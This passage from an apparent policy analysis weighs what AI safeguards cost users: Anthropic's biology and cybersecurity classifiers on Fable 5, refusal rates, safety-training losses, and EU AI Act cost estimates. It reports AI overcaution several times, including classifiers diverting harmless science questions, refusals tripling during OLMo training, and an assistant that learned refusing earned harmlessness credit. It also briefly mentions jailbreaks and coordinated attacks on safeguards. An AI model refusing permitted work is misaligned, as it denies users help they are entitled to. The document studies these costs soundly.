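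These averages don't show how the safeguards affected chemists. In 2025 the chemical-weapons classifiers blocked an extra 3.4 percent of ordinary users' chemistry questions and 26 percent of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. Sharma and colleagues expected these rates to fall as classifiers improved, but did not predict by how much. Cunningham and colleagues later found that the probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with. The final system combines a probe with a classifier, so it could be better or worse for scientists than before.

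### Biology questions in Claude Fable 5

Five months after reporting a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, Anthropic released a model with far more intrusive safeguards. In its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it had long blocked a narrow range of questions about biological weapons but was no longer certain that this was enough. The new models were better at real laboratory problems, and Anthropic also worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with dangerous research. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

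The company's launch figure of less than 5 percent of sessions covers hacking and attempts to copy the model as well as biology, and it counts sessions, whereas the January figure counted single requests. Even so, the loss of helpfulness had clearly grown. Suppose 4 percent of sessions were affected, every session had ten requests, and one request was diverted in each affected session. The safeguards would then have diverted 0.4 percent of all requests, eight times the share that the January system refused, although a diversion inconveniences the user less than a refusal.

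pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over the diversions. Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 partly on its promise for science, which probably made the backlash worse. The company had expected some frustration and said it would narrow the safeguards as soon as possible, but set no target.

Anthropic's August classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. To build it, the company rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. People asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework would see far fewer fallbacks, and doctors would get more help with clinical tasks. Diverted requests also now went to Opus 5, a newer model than the one used in June, so users probably lost less helpfulness with each remaining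 fallback.

Anthropic has described the 85 percent reduction in two ways that aren't equivalent. In August, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September with the next version of the model, applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose that out of every 100 fallbacks in June, 80 came from elementary or medical questions and 20 from professional research. If only the first group fell by 85 percent, 12 of those fallbacks would remain along with all 20 from professional research, so the overall reduction would be 68 percent and researchers would see no reduction.

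Professional biologists gained little from the August update. Fable 5 continued to divert questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Fable 5.1 kept that restriction in September. By late 2026 the newest version was Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still advised professional biologists against using any of the three versions. The page gives 6 August as the date of the latest change to the biology classifier.

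The same page describes effects on users that a count of fallbacks would not include. After one request is diverted, a conversation in Anthropic's apps stays on the older model until the user switches back, which may trigger another fallback if the flagged request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files and search results, so content the user never typed can trigger them. Customers who pay by usage are charged for a blocked biology request even if Fable has not begun to answer, then charged separately for the older model's answer. Anthropic says it bills this way to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that false positives are rarest in the categories where it does so.

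Some researchers can now avoid the restriction. Mythos 5.1 is the counterpart of Fable 5.1 for vetted users. In September, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists, developed with the US government. Only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites life scientists to apply for the next version through the same programme. The programme restores much of the lost helpfulness for those it admits, but they must apply and wait.

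OpenAI has a similar scheme. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* candidly states that OpenAI's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", but "high friction" is too vague to compare with a later measurement.

### The cybersecurity safeguards went up and then down

The helpfulness lost to Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards rose before it fell. The classifier that Anthropic added after the June jailbreak flagged more harmless coding requests than before. AInauten, an AI news site, relayed a report that the returning model scored about 10 points lower on one benchmark than it had in June. This figure is third-hand and comes with few details about the testing method, but a drop would fit what Anthropic had said about the classifier.

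In September Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Blocking such a search had been correct under the old rules but now counted as a false positive. As in the cases where an agency softened a rule before it took effect, the burden on users fell partly because the safeguard was loosened.

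The size of the reduction also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably included the stricter July classifier. Suppose interventions had doubled in July, from 10 to 20 per thousand sessions. A 60 percent cut would leave 8, only a fifth below the level at launch. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but doesn't say how many fewer. It also says it kept a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, and that the safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

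The September announcement also contains a better measurement than any of these percentages. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, so the gap between their scores is close to the total performance lost to those safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model carries out programming tasks on its own, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. The loss of about 5 points remained even though the fallback model finished the tasks that the safeguards interrupted. It includes some random variation and applies to one kind of work. If Anthropic published both scores with every release, outsiders could track the loss over time.

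### Was the alternative a delay?

The dates support Anthropic's argument that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The better classifier arrived just over eight weeks after the launch. Had Anthropic waited for it, programmers, lawyers and everyone else would have gone without Fable 5 until August. (They went without it for more than two weeks in June anyway, because of the export controls.)

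If delay really was the alternative, biologists lost almost nothing to the block during those eight weeks, apart from the annoyance of paying for a model that kept handing over to another. In either case, they could use Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5 for the blocked work. A biologist who complained that Fable 5 was useless for virology was comparing it with an unrestricted Fable 5. The loss was large by that comparison, but Anthropic was never going to release an unrestricted version to the general public in June.

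But Anthropic could have started on the precise classifier earlier, which would have required more development work and might have avoided the delay entirely. It could also have had an access programme for biologists ready at launch. In June, Anthropic announced that some biomedical researchers would be able to join one "in the coming weeks", and in September it was reporting its first participants. The June statement is one of the few in Anthropic's record that resembles a checkable forecast, and it seems to have been optimistic.

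The company also made the argument in August, when it already knew how long the work had taken, and it had a commercial interest in releasing early. Neither point makes the argument wrong. The argument can justify blocking a student's homework question in June, but it can't justify diverting a virologist's question in December, and Anthropic doesn't use it for that. The remaining block rests on the claim that these requests are dangerous in the wrong hands, which a regulator would have to judge as a claim about risk.

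### Safety training

Developers have been reporting losses from training, and then reducing them, since before ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They reversed much of this decline by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, but still did worse on translation and two reading tests. Most of this training was meant to make the model follow instructions, so the losses weren't due to safety training alone.

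The problem returned with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave such models safety training after they had learned to reason. The models became safer but worse at reasoning. Training on short, blunt refusals improved safety more, but also harmed reasoning more, than training on examples that included some thinking before the answer.

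Sun and colleagues tested a gentler method, orthogonal gradient projection, on Llama 3.1. It prevented only about 3 points of the 10-point loss on IFEval, and training took about 60 percent longer.

These papers used different models and tests, and GPT-3 had few of the reasoning abilities that Huang and colleagues were trying to preserve, so comparing them by date can't show that the performance lost to safety training has been shrinking. Each paper shows only that one method reduced performance less than another on the same model. The method with the larger loss is often the simplest one available, which researchers include as a baseline. Regulators should therefore be wary when a developer bases its claim about lost helpfulness on the simplest form of safety training, just as earlier regulators should have been wary of cost estimates that assumed standard equipment.

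### Which cases look like overestimates

| Safeguard | Earlier cost | Later cost | Does it resemble an overestimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, refusals | 44% of traffic | 1.74% with the same constitution | Yes, if anyone had used the prototype as a forecast |
| Constitutional Classifiers, computing | 23.7% of the model's cost | About 1%, on a more expensive model | Yes, after a temporary rise of half |
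| Fable 5, elementary biology and medicine | Almost everything diverted | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Yes, within two months |
| Fable 5, professional biology | Almost everything diverted | A large share still diverted | No, except for vetted researchers |
| Fable 5, cybersecurity | More false positives after the July classifier | About 60% fewer interventions | Partly, but Anthropic also relaxed the rules |
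| Safety training of Llama 3.1 | 10 points lost on IFEval | 7 points lost | Slightly, and training took longer |

The classifiers are the closest match to the older cases. Suppose that in late 2024 a government had proposed to make such classifiers compulsory, and a developer had objected that they would block 44 percent of all requests. That figure would have been an honest measurement, but within months it would have been about 25 times too high. Like the vinyl chloride estimates, it would have been too high because it left out a less burdensome method that nobody had yet assessed. Prototypes are especially likely to mislead in this way, because researchers build them to find out whether something works and leave reducing the drawbacks for later.

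The cases do not show that AI developers exaggerate. In the older studies, the inflated figures came largely from firms resisting a rule. Anthropic, by contrast, was promoting its classifiers when it published these numbers, so it had an incentive to make their drawbacks look small. Its early figures were high because the early systems were crude. These cases therefore give a regulator no reason to raise or lower the four-in-five starting assumption about firms that oppose a rule.

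Company announcements are also not a fair sample, because companies announce reductions in false positives but may not report increases. Anthropic disclosed the increase in July without giving a figure, but gave percentages for the reductions in August and September. Results from outside tests are more mixed. RefusalBench found that Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly refused far more often than its predecessor, while BioTIER found that Google's new filter for Gemini 3.1 Pro barely affected harmless prompts.

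Costs could also rise again, because developers may need to block more as models become more capable. Engineers can reduce the cost of a given safeguard, and Anthropic's did so very quickly. Its narrow classifiers refused 0.05 percent of traffic in January, but by June the company no longer trusted a narrow block on biology. Anyone who forecasts that safeguards will cost less on the next model has to assume that it won't need broader ones.

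## Judging claims that safety costs nothing or pays for itself

Anthropic made its classifiers much cheaper to run, and some researchers say that other safeguards already cost nothing. If such a claim is wrong, it understates the cost, so a regulator can't dismiss it as the usual exaggeration by a firm resisting a rule. But a regulator who accepts a wrong claim may impose a loss on users that nobody has weighed.

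The weakest version of the claim is that nobody could measure a loss. A stronger version is that large models lose nothing, even if small ones do. The strongest is that safety work makes a model more capable, which would be a negative alignment tax.

### What researchers have claimed

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe an Anthropic project in which AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods reduced all ten faults "while preserving general capabilities". *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) tests a method much like the gentler one that Sun and colleagues used. The paper reports losses of at most 1 percent on most tests of general ability,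 and 2.67 percent at worst.

Before ChatGPT was released, two papers by Anthropic researchers reported that alignment did not make large models perform worse. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found this for modest alignment measures. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a more thorough method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to write answers that the second model rates highly. Small models became worse at a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) improved on tests without worked examples and did as well as before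 on tests with them. Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training harms large models.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) goes further, arguing that some alignment techniques make models so much more useful that even a company indifferent to safety has to adopt them. Its main example is RLHF, which all the major developers use. The essay calls the idea fairly speculative and acknowledges that developers would still sometimes have to choose between a little more performance and a little more safety.

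### A geometric account

Whether a safeguard can make a model safer without making it less helpful depends on how much the same change affects what the model can do. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) treats this as a geometry problem. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and each list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in that space and each capability to another. Training moves the points, and moving them in the safety direction makes the model safer.

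To get the tax rate, Young projects the safety direction onto the space of capabilities and squares the length of the result:

τ = ‖P_C v‖².

Here v is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the safety direction, C is the space that the capability directions span, and P_C v is the shadow the arrow casts on that space. For a single capability at an angle α to safety, this becomes

τ = (cos α)².

When α is 90 degrees, cos α is 0, so the tax rate is 0 and the developer can improve safety without affecting the capability. When α is 60 degrees, cos α is 0.5 and the tax rate is 0.25.

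At a rate τ of 0.25, a developer who keeps the capability unchanged gives up about 13 percent of the possible safety gain. The rate doesn't mean that the model loses a quarter of its ability. If training can shift the model by a distance B, the largest safety gain that leaves the capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ), or about 0.87B.

The tax rate also doesn't show whether safety work helps or harms the capability, because squaring the cosine removes its minus sign. A developer who pursues only safety changes the capability by B cos α. The capability improves by 0.5B at 60 degrees and falls by 0.5B at 120 degrees, but the tax rate is 0.25 in both cases. Under the paper's formulas, safety and capability rise together at an angle near zero and conflict most at 180 degrees, although Young describes an angle near zero as the hardest case, where any safety gain reduces capability. A developer who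 quotes a tax rate should also give the angle.

Young splits the rate into a part that shrinks as models grow and a part that doesn't. The shrinking part comes from crowding, since a model with too few dimensions has to store unrelated things in overlapping directions. It averages about m/d, where m is the number of capabilities unrelated to safety and d is the number of dimensions. With 40 such capabilities and 4,000 dimensions, it is 0.01. Doubling d halves it, unless m doubles too. The permanent part exists because some tasks overlap. Persuasion and manipulation both require understanding what the reader believes, and advanced chemistry includes the knowledge needed to make dangerous compounds. If Young is right, the claim that large models lose nothing could hold for arithmetic but not for toxicology.

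No experiment has tested this theory. Young points out that several earlier results fit it but would fit any similar theory equally well. The linear assumption may fail, particularly when training changes a model a lot. The theory also describes average behaviour, not behaviour under attack, and assumes that someone has identified the right safety direction.

Evidence is mixed on whether bigger models lose less helpfulness when made safer. Bai and colleagues varied the weight that their preference models, which predict people's choices, gave to harmlessness. Raising that weight tenfold cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion. *The Alignment Veto* found almost no relationship between size and extra refusals on sensitive questions across 17 models (a correlation of 0.17). With so few models, the true correlation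 could lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.6, so this doesn't refute Bai and colleagues, but a regulator can't assume that a bigger model will wrongly refuse less. GPT-5, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, had almost no extra refusals and the most accurate answers to the sensitive questions, so a small loss of helpfulness is at least achievable.

### Was it safety that helped?

Bai and colleagues trained their models to be helpful and harmless at the same time, then compared them with a raw model that had learned only to continue text. Much of being helpful is following instructions, which is itself a capability. The researchers presumed that their models also improved at programming because they had become better at following instructions. The other tests suggest the same thing, because the raw model did as well as the trained one once it was given a few worked examples, which show a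 model what kind of answer the tester wants.

Popular measures of alignment have a similar problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with a general capability score calculated from a dozen ordinary benchmarks. The correlation with general capability was 79 percent for MT-Bench, which rates how well a model handles conversations, and 62 percent for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so these "alignment" tests measure capability about as well as the capability tests do. A developer could train a larger model, see both scores rise, and claim that safety and capability improve together.

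A reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected to its main example, RLHF, arguing that the model would probably have become even more capable if raters had been told to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm. The authors replied that RLHF explains most of the difference between GPT-4 and its raw base model, which goes far beyond whether the model will say rude things. Both points can be true. If a raw model scores 50 on a test of usefulness, a version trained only to be helpful scores 72, and a version trained to be both helpful and harmless scores 70, then RLHF has added 20 points but would have added 22 without the harmlessness training.

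A regulator deciding about a safeguard needs to see the model both with and without it, and so should ask for the version trained only to be helpful. Bai and colleagues built such models and found them far easier to provoke into harmful answers. They also found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Preference models that learned only from judgements about helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. One early assistant became very hard to misuse but not very helpful, because refusing was an easy way to get a good harmlessness score. The researchers partly fixed this by including more helpfulness prompts in training.

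### What the tests could have missed

Chen and colleagues avoided the baseline problem by comparing each model before and after the new training, starting with models that could already follow instructions. Their weak point is the test for lost capability. They used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, and rejected a training method only if the trained model's error range on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

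With so few prompts, a method could lose up to roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. IFEval scores fell for all ten of the winning methods, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it's unlikely that all ten were. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would have fallen about one time in 1,000, though the true probability is higher because the methods share five starting models and one set of prompts. According to an appendix, the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, so catching a 2-point loss by the same rule would take about 36 times as many, or some 7,000.

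An average can also hide a loss that the test did detect. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues wrote millions of synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, about AI systems that behave well. They added these to the text from which a model with 6.9 billion parameters first learned. On questions about the same scenarios, the raw model chose the bad action 9 percent of the time instead of 45 percent. The paper describes the effect on capability as marginal, with the average score falling by 2 to 4 points. These are the scores, in percent, after all the models had gone through the same further training:

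| Test | No added documents | Added throughout | Added in the last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53 | 51 | 47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 35 | 30 | 37 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 66 | 55 | 58 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| CUTE (letters and spelling) | 33 | 31 | 32 |
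| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 |

PIQA questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50. The model that saw the documents throughout its training lost 11 of its 16 points above guessing, which is not marginal for anyone who needs the skill PIQA tests. Some of the drop may be chance, because the team trained each model only once.

OpenAI later tried the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports no significant difference in science or programming ability, but also no meaningful improvement in the model's behaviour in realistic tests. This doesn't directly contradict Tice and colleagues, because OpenAI added the documents only late in training and then taught the model to reason. But a safeguard that changes little will usually do little harm to a model's abilities, so a regulator should check that a developer's safety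 gain and its finding of no lost ability come from the same version of the same model.

Some tests miss the affected users. *The Alignment Veto* followed one model, OLMo-32B, through three stages of training. The model refused 9 percent of sensitive survey questions at the first stage, 19 percent at the second and 36 percent at the third, while the accuracy of the answers it did give rose slightly and then stayed level. A test that scored only those answers would have found no loss. Chen and colleagues' three capability tests have a similar gap, because they contain few harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. For larger models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the team did check for wrong refusals and rejected any method that increased them.

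None of this means that a loss is inevitable. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall when the other rises. Their advice applies equally to anyone who assumes that neither will fall.

### Training gains don't carry over to filters

Safety training changes the model, so it can in principle make the answers better. A classifier outside the model only lets each answer through or replaces it with a refusal or a fallback, which will usually be worse for someone with a harmless purpose. The classifier can make the model only very slightly less helpful to legitimate users, but it will hardly ever make it more helpful. Restricted access doesn't improve the answers either, since a biologist who has to apply for permission gets the same model after waiting.

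A filter can make up for the helpfulness it removes if the developer would otherwise have held the model back. The filter then lets everyone use the model sooner, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5's biology block. This gain lasts only as long as the model would have stayed unreleased without the filter.

So RLHF results are very weak evidence about classifiers. A developer that cites Bai and colleagues to show that a cybersecurity filter won't inconvenience programmers is relying on evidence about a different technique.

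### Do rules ever pay for themselves?

Economists have argued for decades about the Porter hypothesis, named after Michael Porter, which holds that a well-designed rule can push firms into innovations that benefit them as well as the public. Taylor, Spurlock and Yang (2015), in *Confronting Regulatory Cost and Quality Expectations*, review which design features matter, including how strict the rule is over time and whether it leaves firms free to choose their technology. They also give the opposing view that regulators know much less than firms about running the business and so tend to hinder innovation. A related objection is that a firm that could profit from a cleaner process shouldn't need a law to make it adopt one.

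The vinyl chloride rule supports Porter's view fairly well, since the process that PVC makers adopted also improved production. Cotton dust is a more doubtful example, because the mills would have bought many of their new machines anyway. An AI developer that credits a safety rule with better products likewise has to consider whether the improvements would have happened without the rule.

Energy standards for household appliances once seemed to cost consumers nothing. Taylor and colleagues studied American standards for room air conditioners, refrigerators, dishwashers, clothes washers and clothes dryers. Prices were lower than the Department of Energy had predicted. Independent tests showed that qualities the rules didn't cover, such as how well a machine cleaned, often improved too. The department had expected its washer standard to drive the dominant design off the market, but manufacturers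 adapted that design within a few years.

The washer standard, issued in 2001, also greatly increased the market share of front-loading machines, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Spinning Out of Control*. Many of them grew mould. KSAT's *Why is washer mold still a problem?* (2020) reported five class-action lawsuits covering more than 11 million machines, though not all of those were mouldy. Morgenstern mentions a national settlement for owners of front-loaders made between 2001 and 2010, and says the study of the standards may not have counted cleaning the machine after use, extra hot rinses and service calls.

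The study's quality scores came largely from laboratory tests by Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation. It doesn't test washing machines for mould, because mould depends too much on the owner's home and habits, such as how humid the room is and whether people wash in cold water. The tests were accurate about what they measured, but the loss was in something they didn't measure. AI benchmarks can miss losses in the same way if they leave out people whose work resembles something dangerous.

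The mould doesn't prove that the standard was a mistake. Some people would have bought front-loaders without it, and one manufacturer says that redesign has since made the problem much rarer. The evidence on reliability conflicts. *Measuring Energy Efficiency* argues that the washer and refrigerator standards made machines less reliable and more expensive to repair, and that earlier reviews largely ignored this. But Taylor and colleagues did look at reliability surveys, and found that reliability had generally improved.

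### Why a developer might understate the cost

A company may want to reassure customers or burden rivals. It may also hope to persuade a government that no rule is needed, by arguing that if safer models are better products, companies will build them without being told to.

Researchers have a more innocent reason to play down losses. Tice and colleagues observe that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it has a low tax. Researchers who want their own technique adopted will therefore be tempted to call a loss of 4 points minimal. Most of the figures above come from people testing their own methods. That doesn't make the figures false, and several of these teams published numbers that weaken their own headline claims, but it is a reason to read the individual results.

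### What a zero-cost claim commits a developer to

Under the gross disproportion test, a duty holder may leave out a safeguard only if its cost exceeds its benefit multiplied by the disproportion factor. If the safeguard costs nothing, the duty holder must adopt it as long as it has any benefit. A developer that says a safeguard is free therefore can't also cite its cost as a reason to leave it out.

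"Free" usually refers only to performance, and the developer may still have to pay for staff, computing and delay. Suppose a safeguard would prevent £10 million of harm and the factor is 3, so the limit is £30 million. The developer says that the safeguard would cost £12 million to build and run, and that users would lose £25 million worth of helpfulness. The total is £37 million, which is over the limit, so the developer may refuse. But if the developer has already published a paper saying that this safeguard causes no loss of helpfulness, the total on that evidence is £12 million, and the developer must adopt it. To refuse, it would have to show that the paper was wrong and that users would lose more than £18 million worth of helpfulness.

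The regulator shouldn't accept the lower figure just because it is convenient. An understated cost gives an inflation ratio below 1, which raises the effective disproportion factor. If the developer claims a quarter of the true cost, a factor of 3 becomes 3 ÷ 0.25 = 12, and the regulator may require a safeguard that costs almost twelve times what it is worth. If the developer claims zero, the effective factor has no upper limit. Users would bear much of the cost, although they had no say in the developer's claim.

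A developer can fairly reply that a claim about one safeguard doesn't commit it to the same claim about another. Anthropic can say, without contradicting itself, that a few thousand training examples make a model more honest with little loss of helpfulness, and that blocking most biology questions makes it useless to biologists. The reply is weaker when the safeguard, model and users are nearly the same as before. If a developer says in March that its classifier has no noticeable effect on programmers, and in June that a rule requiring the same classifier would ruin the product for them, it should have to explain what changed. It may have a good explanation, such as a stricter setting or a new kind of attack. Under the British test, the developer would have to provide that explanation, because the duty holder must prove that the cost is too high.

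## Checking a cost figure before adjusting it

Two statements by the same developer can be compared only if both are about the same cost, and published figures for AI rules often cover different costs. A regulator should check how a figure was calculated before discounting it. A discount allows for exaggeration that the regulator suspects but can't locate. If the regulator can find the error, it should correct it instead, and some errors make the figure too low.

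An assessor can ask six questions, in this order:

1. Who produced the figure, and from what source?
2. Which version of the rule is it for?
3. What would firms have spent anyway?
4. How many firms or systems does the rule cover?
5. Which costs occur once, and which recur?
6. What does the figure leave out?

Following this order can save work, because an estimate needs no further checking if legislators have since dropped the rule. The figures below are for compliance work, so lost helpfulness needs to be measured separately.

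### Who produced the figure

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which could threaten people's safety, rights or livelihoods. In 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also predicted that it would reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

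The €31 billion did not come from a survey of firms. Mueller took the numbers from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had written with two consultancies for the European Commission. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, imagined an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They estimated that meeting the Act's five main requirements, on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight, would cost €29,277 a year, or 17.2 percent of the development cost. Their higher forecast of all AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025 adds up to €182 billion, and

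17.2 percent × €182 billion ≈ €31.3 billion.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) concluded that Mueller had probably done this multiplication and said the result "grossly exaggerates" the cost. CEPS was defending its own work, so it wasn't neutral either, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, put the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year in *The Executive Brief* (2025), assuming that the Act covers 10 percent of AI products. It credited the same 2021 study, but in that study €3.3 billion is the worldwide cost in 2025 if such rules applied everywhere. The EU's share on the same assumptions is €726 million, so DIGITALEUROPE seems to have copied the wrong line.

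The association's director general repeated the €3.3 billion figure in a magazine article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), but left out the 10 percent assumption. The headline also brought back Mueller's total, with no explanation in the article. All these figures come from one calculation about an imaginary system, but someone who came across them separately might think that several sources had found the Act very expensive.

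### Which version of the rule

Mueller's figure is for the Commission's proposal of April 2021. The Act that became law in 2024 also has duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which the 2021 estimates didn't cover. The rules may change again, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying its laws on AI, cybersecurity and data. Its *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) predicted savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That is another ex ante estimate, from the body promoting the change, and it doesn't give the AI Act's share of the savings.

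Low figures can have the same problem. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying would cost developers of large general-purpose models between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of what they invest in each model. The Future Society, a non-profit that was arguing for stricter rules at the time, based the estimate on the European Parliament's draft because it was the most demanding text under negotiation. Legislators then adopted a different text, so this isn't an estimate for the final law either.

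### What firms would have spent anyway

After reaching the 17 percent figure, Renda and colleagues deducted the cost of work that companies would do without the Act, such as making sure that a system is accurate enough to sell. They assumed that IT companies would avoid half the cost and that other industries would gradually catch up, with the average saving reaching 36 percent in 2025. This lowers the five-year total from €31.3 billion to €24.2 billion. The deduction is fairly speculative because it rests on an index of how heavily each industry uses data, and the researchers simply chose 50 percent as the maximum saving.

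When the Commission made this objection, Mueller told Tech Monitor that if companies already did the work, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". The Commission replied that safety and fundamental rights can't depend on companies' goodwill. Mueller's point doesn't justify the €31 billion figure, but a regulator should take it seriously and leave work that companies already do out of the law's benefit as well as its cost, as with the cotton mills' new machines.

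The sharpest disagreement about existing practice concerned quality management systems, which are documented procedures for keeping a product up to standard. Mueller said that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000, or about 40 percent of its profits. The study has a figure that high only for a company with 100 employees that has no quality management system. Setting everything up could cost that company €330,050, and running it would cost €71,400 a year. Mueller applied the total to a business of up to 50 employees, for which the study has lower figures:

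| Company with 50 employees, one product | Cost in the first year | Share of a €1 million profit |
|---|---|---|
| No quality management system | €216,000 to €319,000 | 22 to 32% |
| Existing system that needs upgrading | €159,000 to €202,000 | 16 to 20% |

(The €1 million is the profit implied by Mueller's 40 percent.)

The Commission said most of the affected companies already had such systems, because other product safety laws cover those companies. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, the Commission's staff thought it would be "misleading" to count the systems as a cost of the Act. Mueller answered that this would favour established companies over new ones. Both may be right, since a start-up would have to build a system that an established maker of medical devices already has.

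Mueller also said his figure took quality management systems into account. But the five requirements alone come to €31.3 billion, so this part of the dispute seems to affect the small-business figure much more than the total.

Bonefeld-Dahl's article makes the same mistake more obviously. Bonefeld-Dahl writes that a manufacturer of machinery or medical devices with 50 workers would face initial costs of at least €320,000. This is the study's highest figure for a company of that size with no quality management system. Yet the article's main argument is that these manufacturers already follow the world's strictest product rules. If so, most of them should already have a quality management system.

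### How many systems the rule covers

Mueller's €31 billion total is too high mainly because it includes every AI system in the EU, while the Act's main requirements apply only to high-risk ones. Renda and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of systems would be high-risk, and the Commission expected 5 to 15 percent.

Mueller called the 10 percent figure arbitrary and replied that the industries on the Act's high-risk list make up as much as 35 percent of the European economy. CEPS pointed out that the Act lists particular uses within those industries. In education, for example, a system is high-risk if it assesses students or helps decide who gets a place, but not if it schedules lessons. Mueller argued more convincingly that the definitions were vague and that regulators could lengthen the list later.

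The choice between 10 and 35 percent affects the five-year total, but neither share gives €31 billion. The table shows the total for each share, using the study's higher forecast of investment.

| Share of AI systems covered | Existing practice ignored | Existing practice deducted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion | €3.6 billion |
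| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 5% | €1.6 billion | €1.2 billion |

The total is about a third of the published one with Mueller's own share and no deductions, and about a thirteenth under the study's assumptions. In the second case, correcting the coverage reduces the total by a factor of 10, and deducting existing practice reduces it by a further factor of 1.3.

### What recurs

Bonefeld-Dahl's article puts a small manufacturer's initial costs at up to €600,000, plus up to €150,000 a year. Its footnote cites a study by the German AI Association that lists €300,000 for operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. These add up to €600,000, but the footnote describes the €300,000 as annual, and a letter from DIGITALEUROPE (2026) describes the personnel cost as annual too. About two thirds of the "initial" cost therefore seems to recur, and the article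 may count some of it again in the yearly amount.

The CEPS study may have the opposite fault. Renda and colleagues call the €29,277 an annual cost, but they seem to apply it only to systems bought with that year's investment. If every system bought since 2022 were still in use and incurred the cost again, the EU's cost in 2025 would be about €1.8 billion instead of €726 million.

### What the figure leaves out

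The €726 million also excludes the formal assessment that a system may need before it goes on sale. Renda and colleagues put that at another €727 million in 2025. They left out legal fees and the cost of waiting for certification. They also valued companies' own work at €32 an hour, which most experts at their workshop thought too low for AI specialists. Doubling that rate would raise the cost per system from €29,277 to about €40,000.

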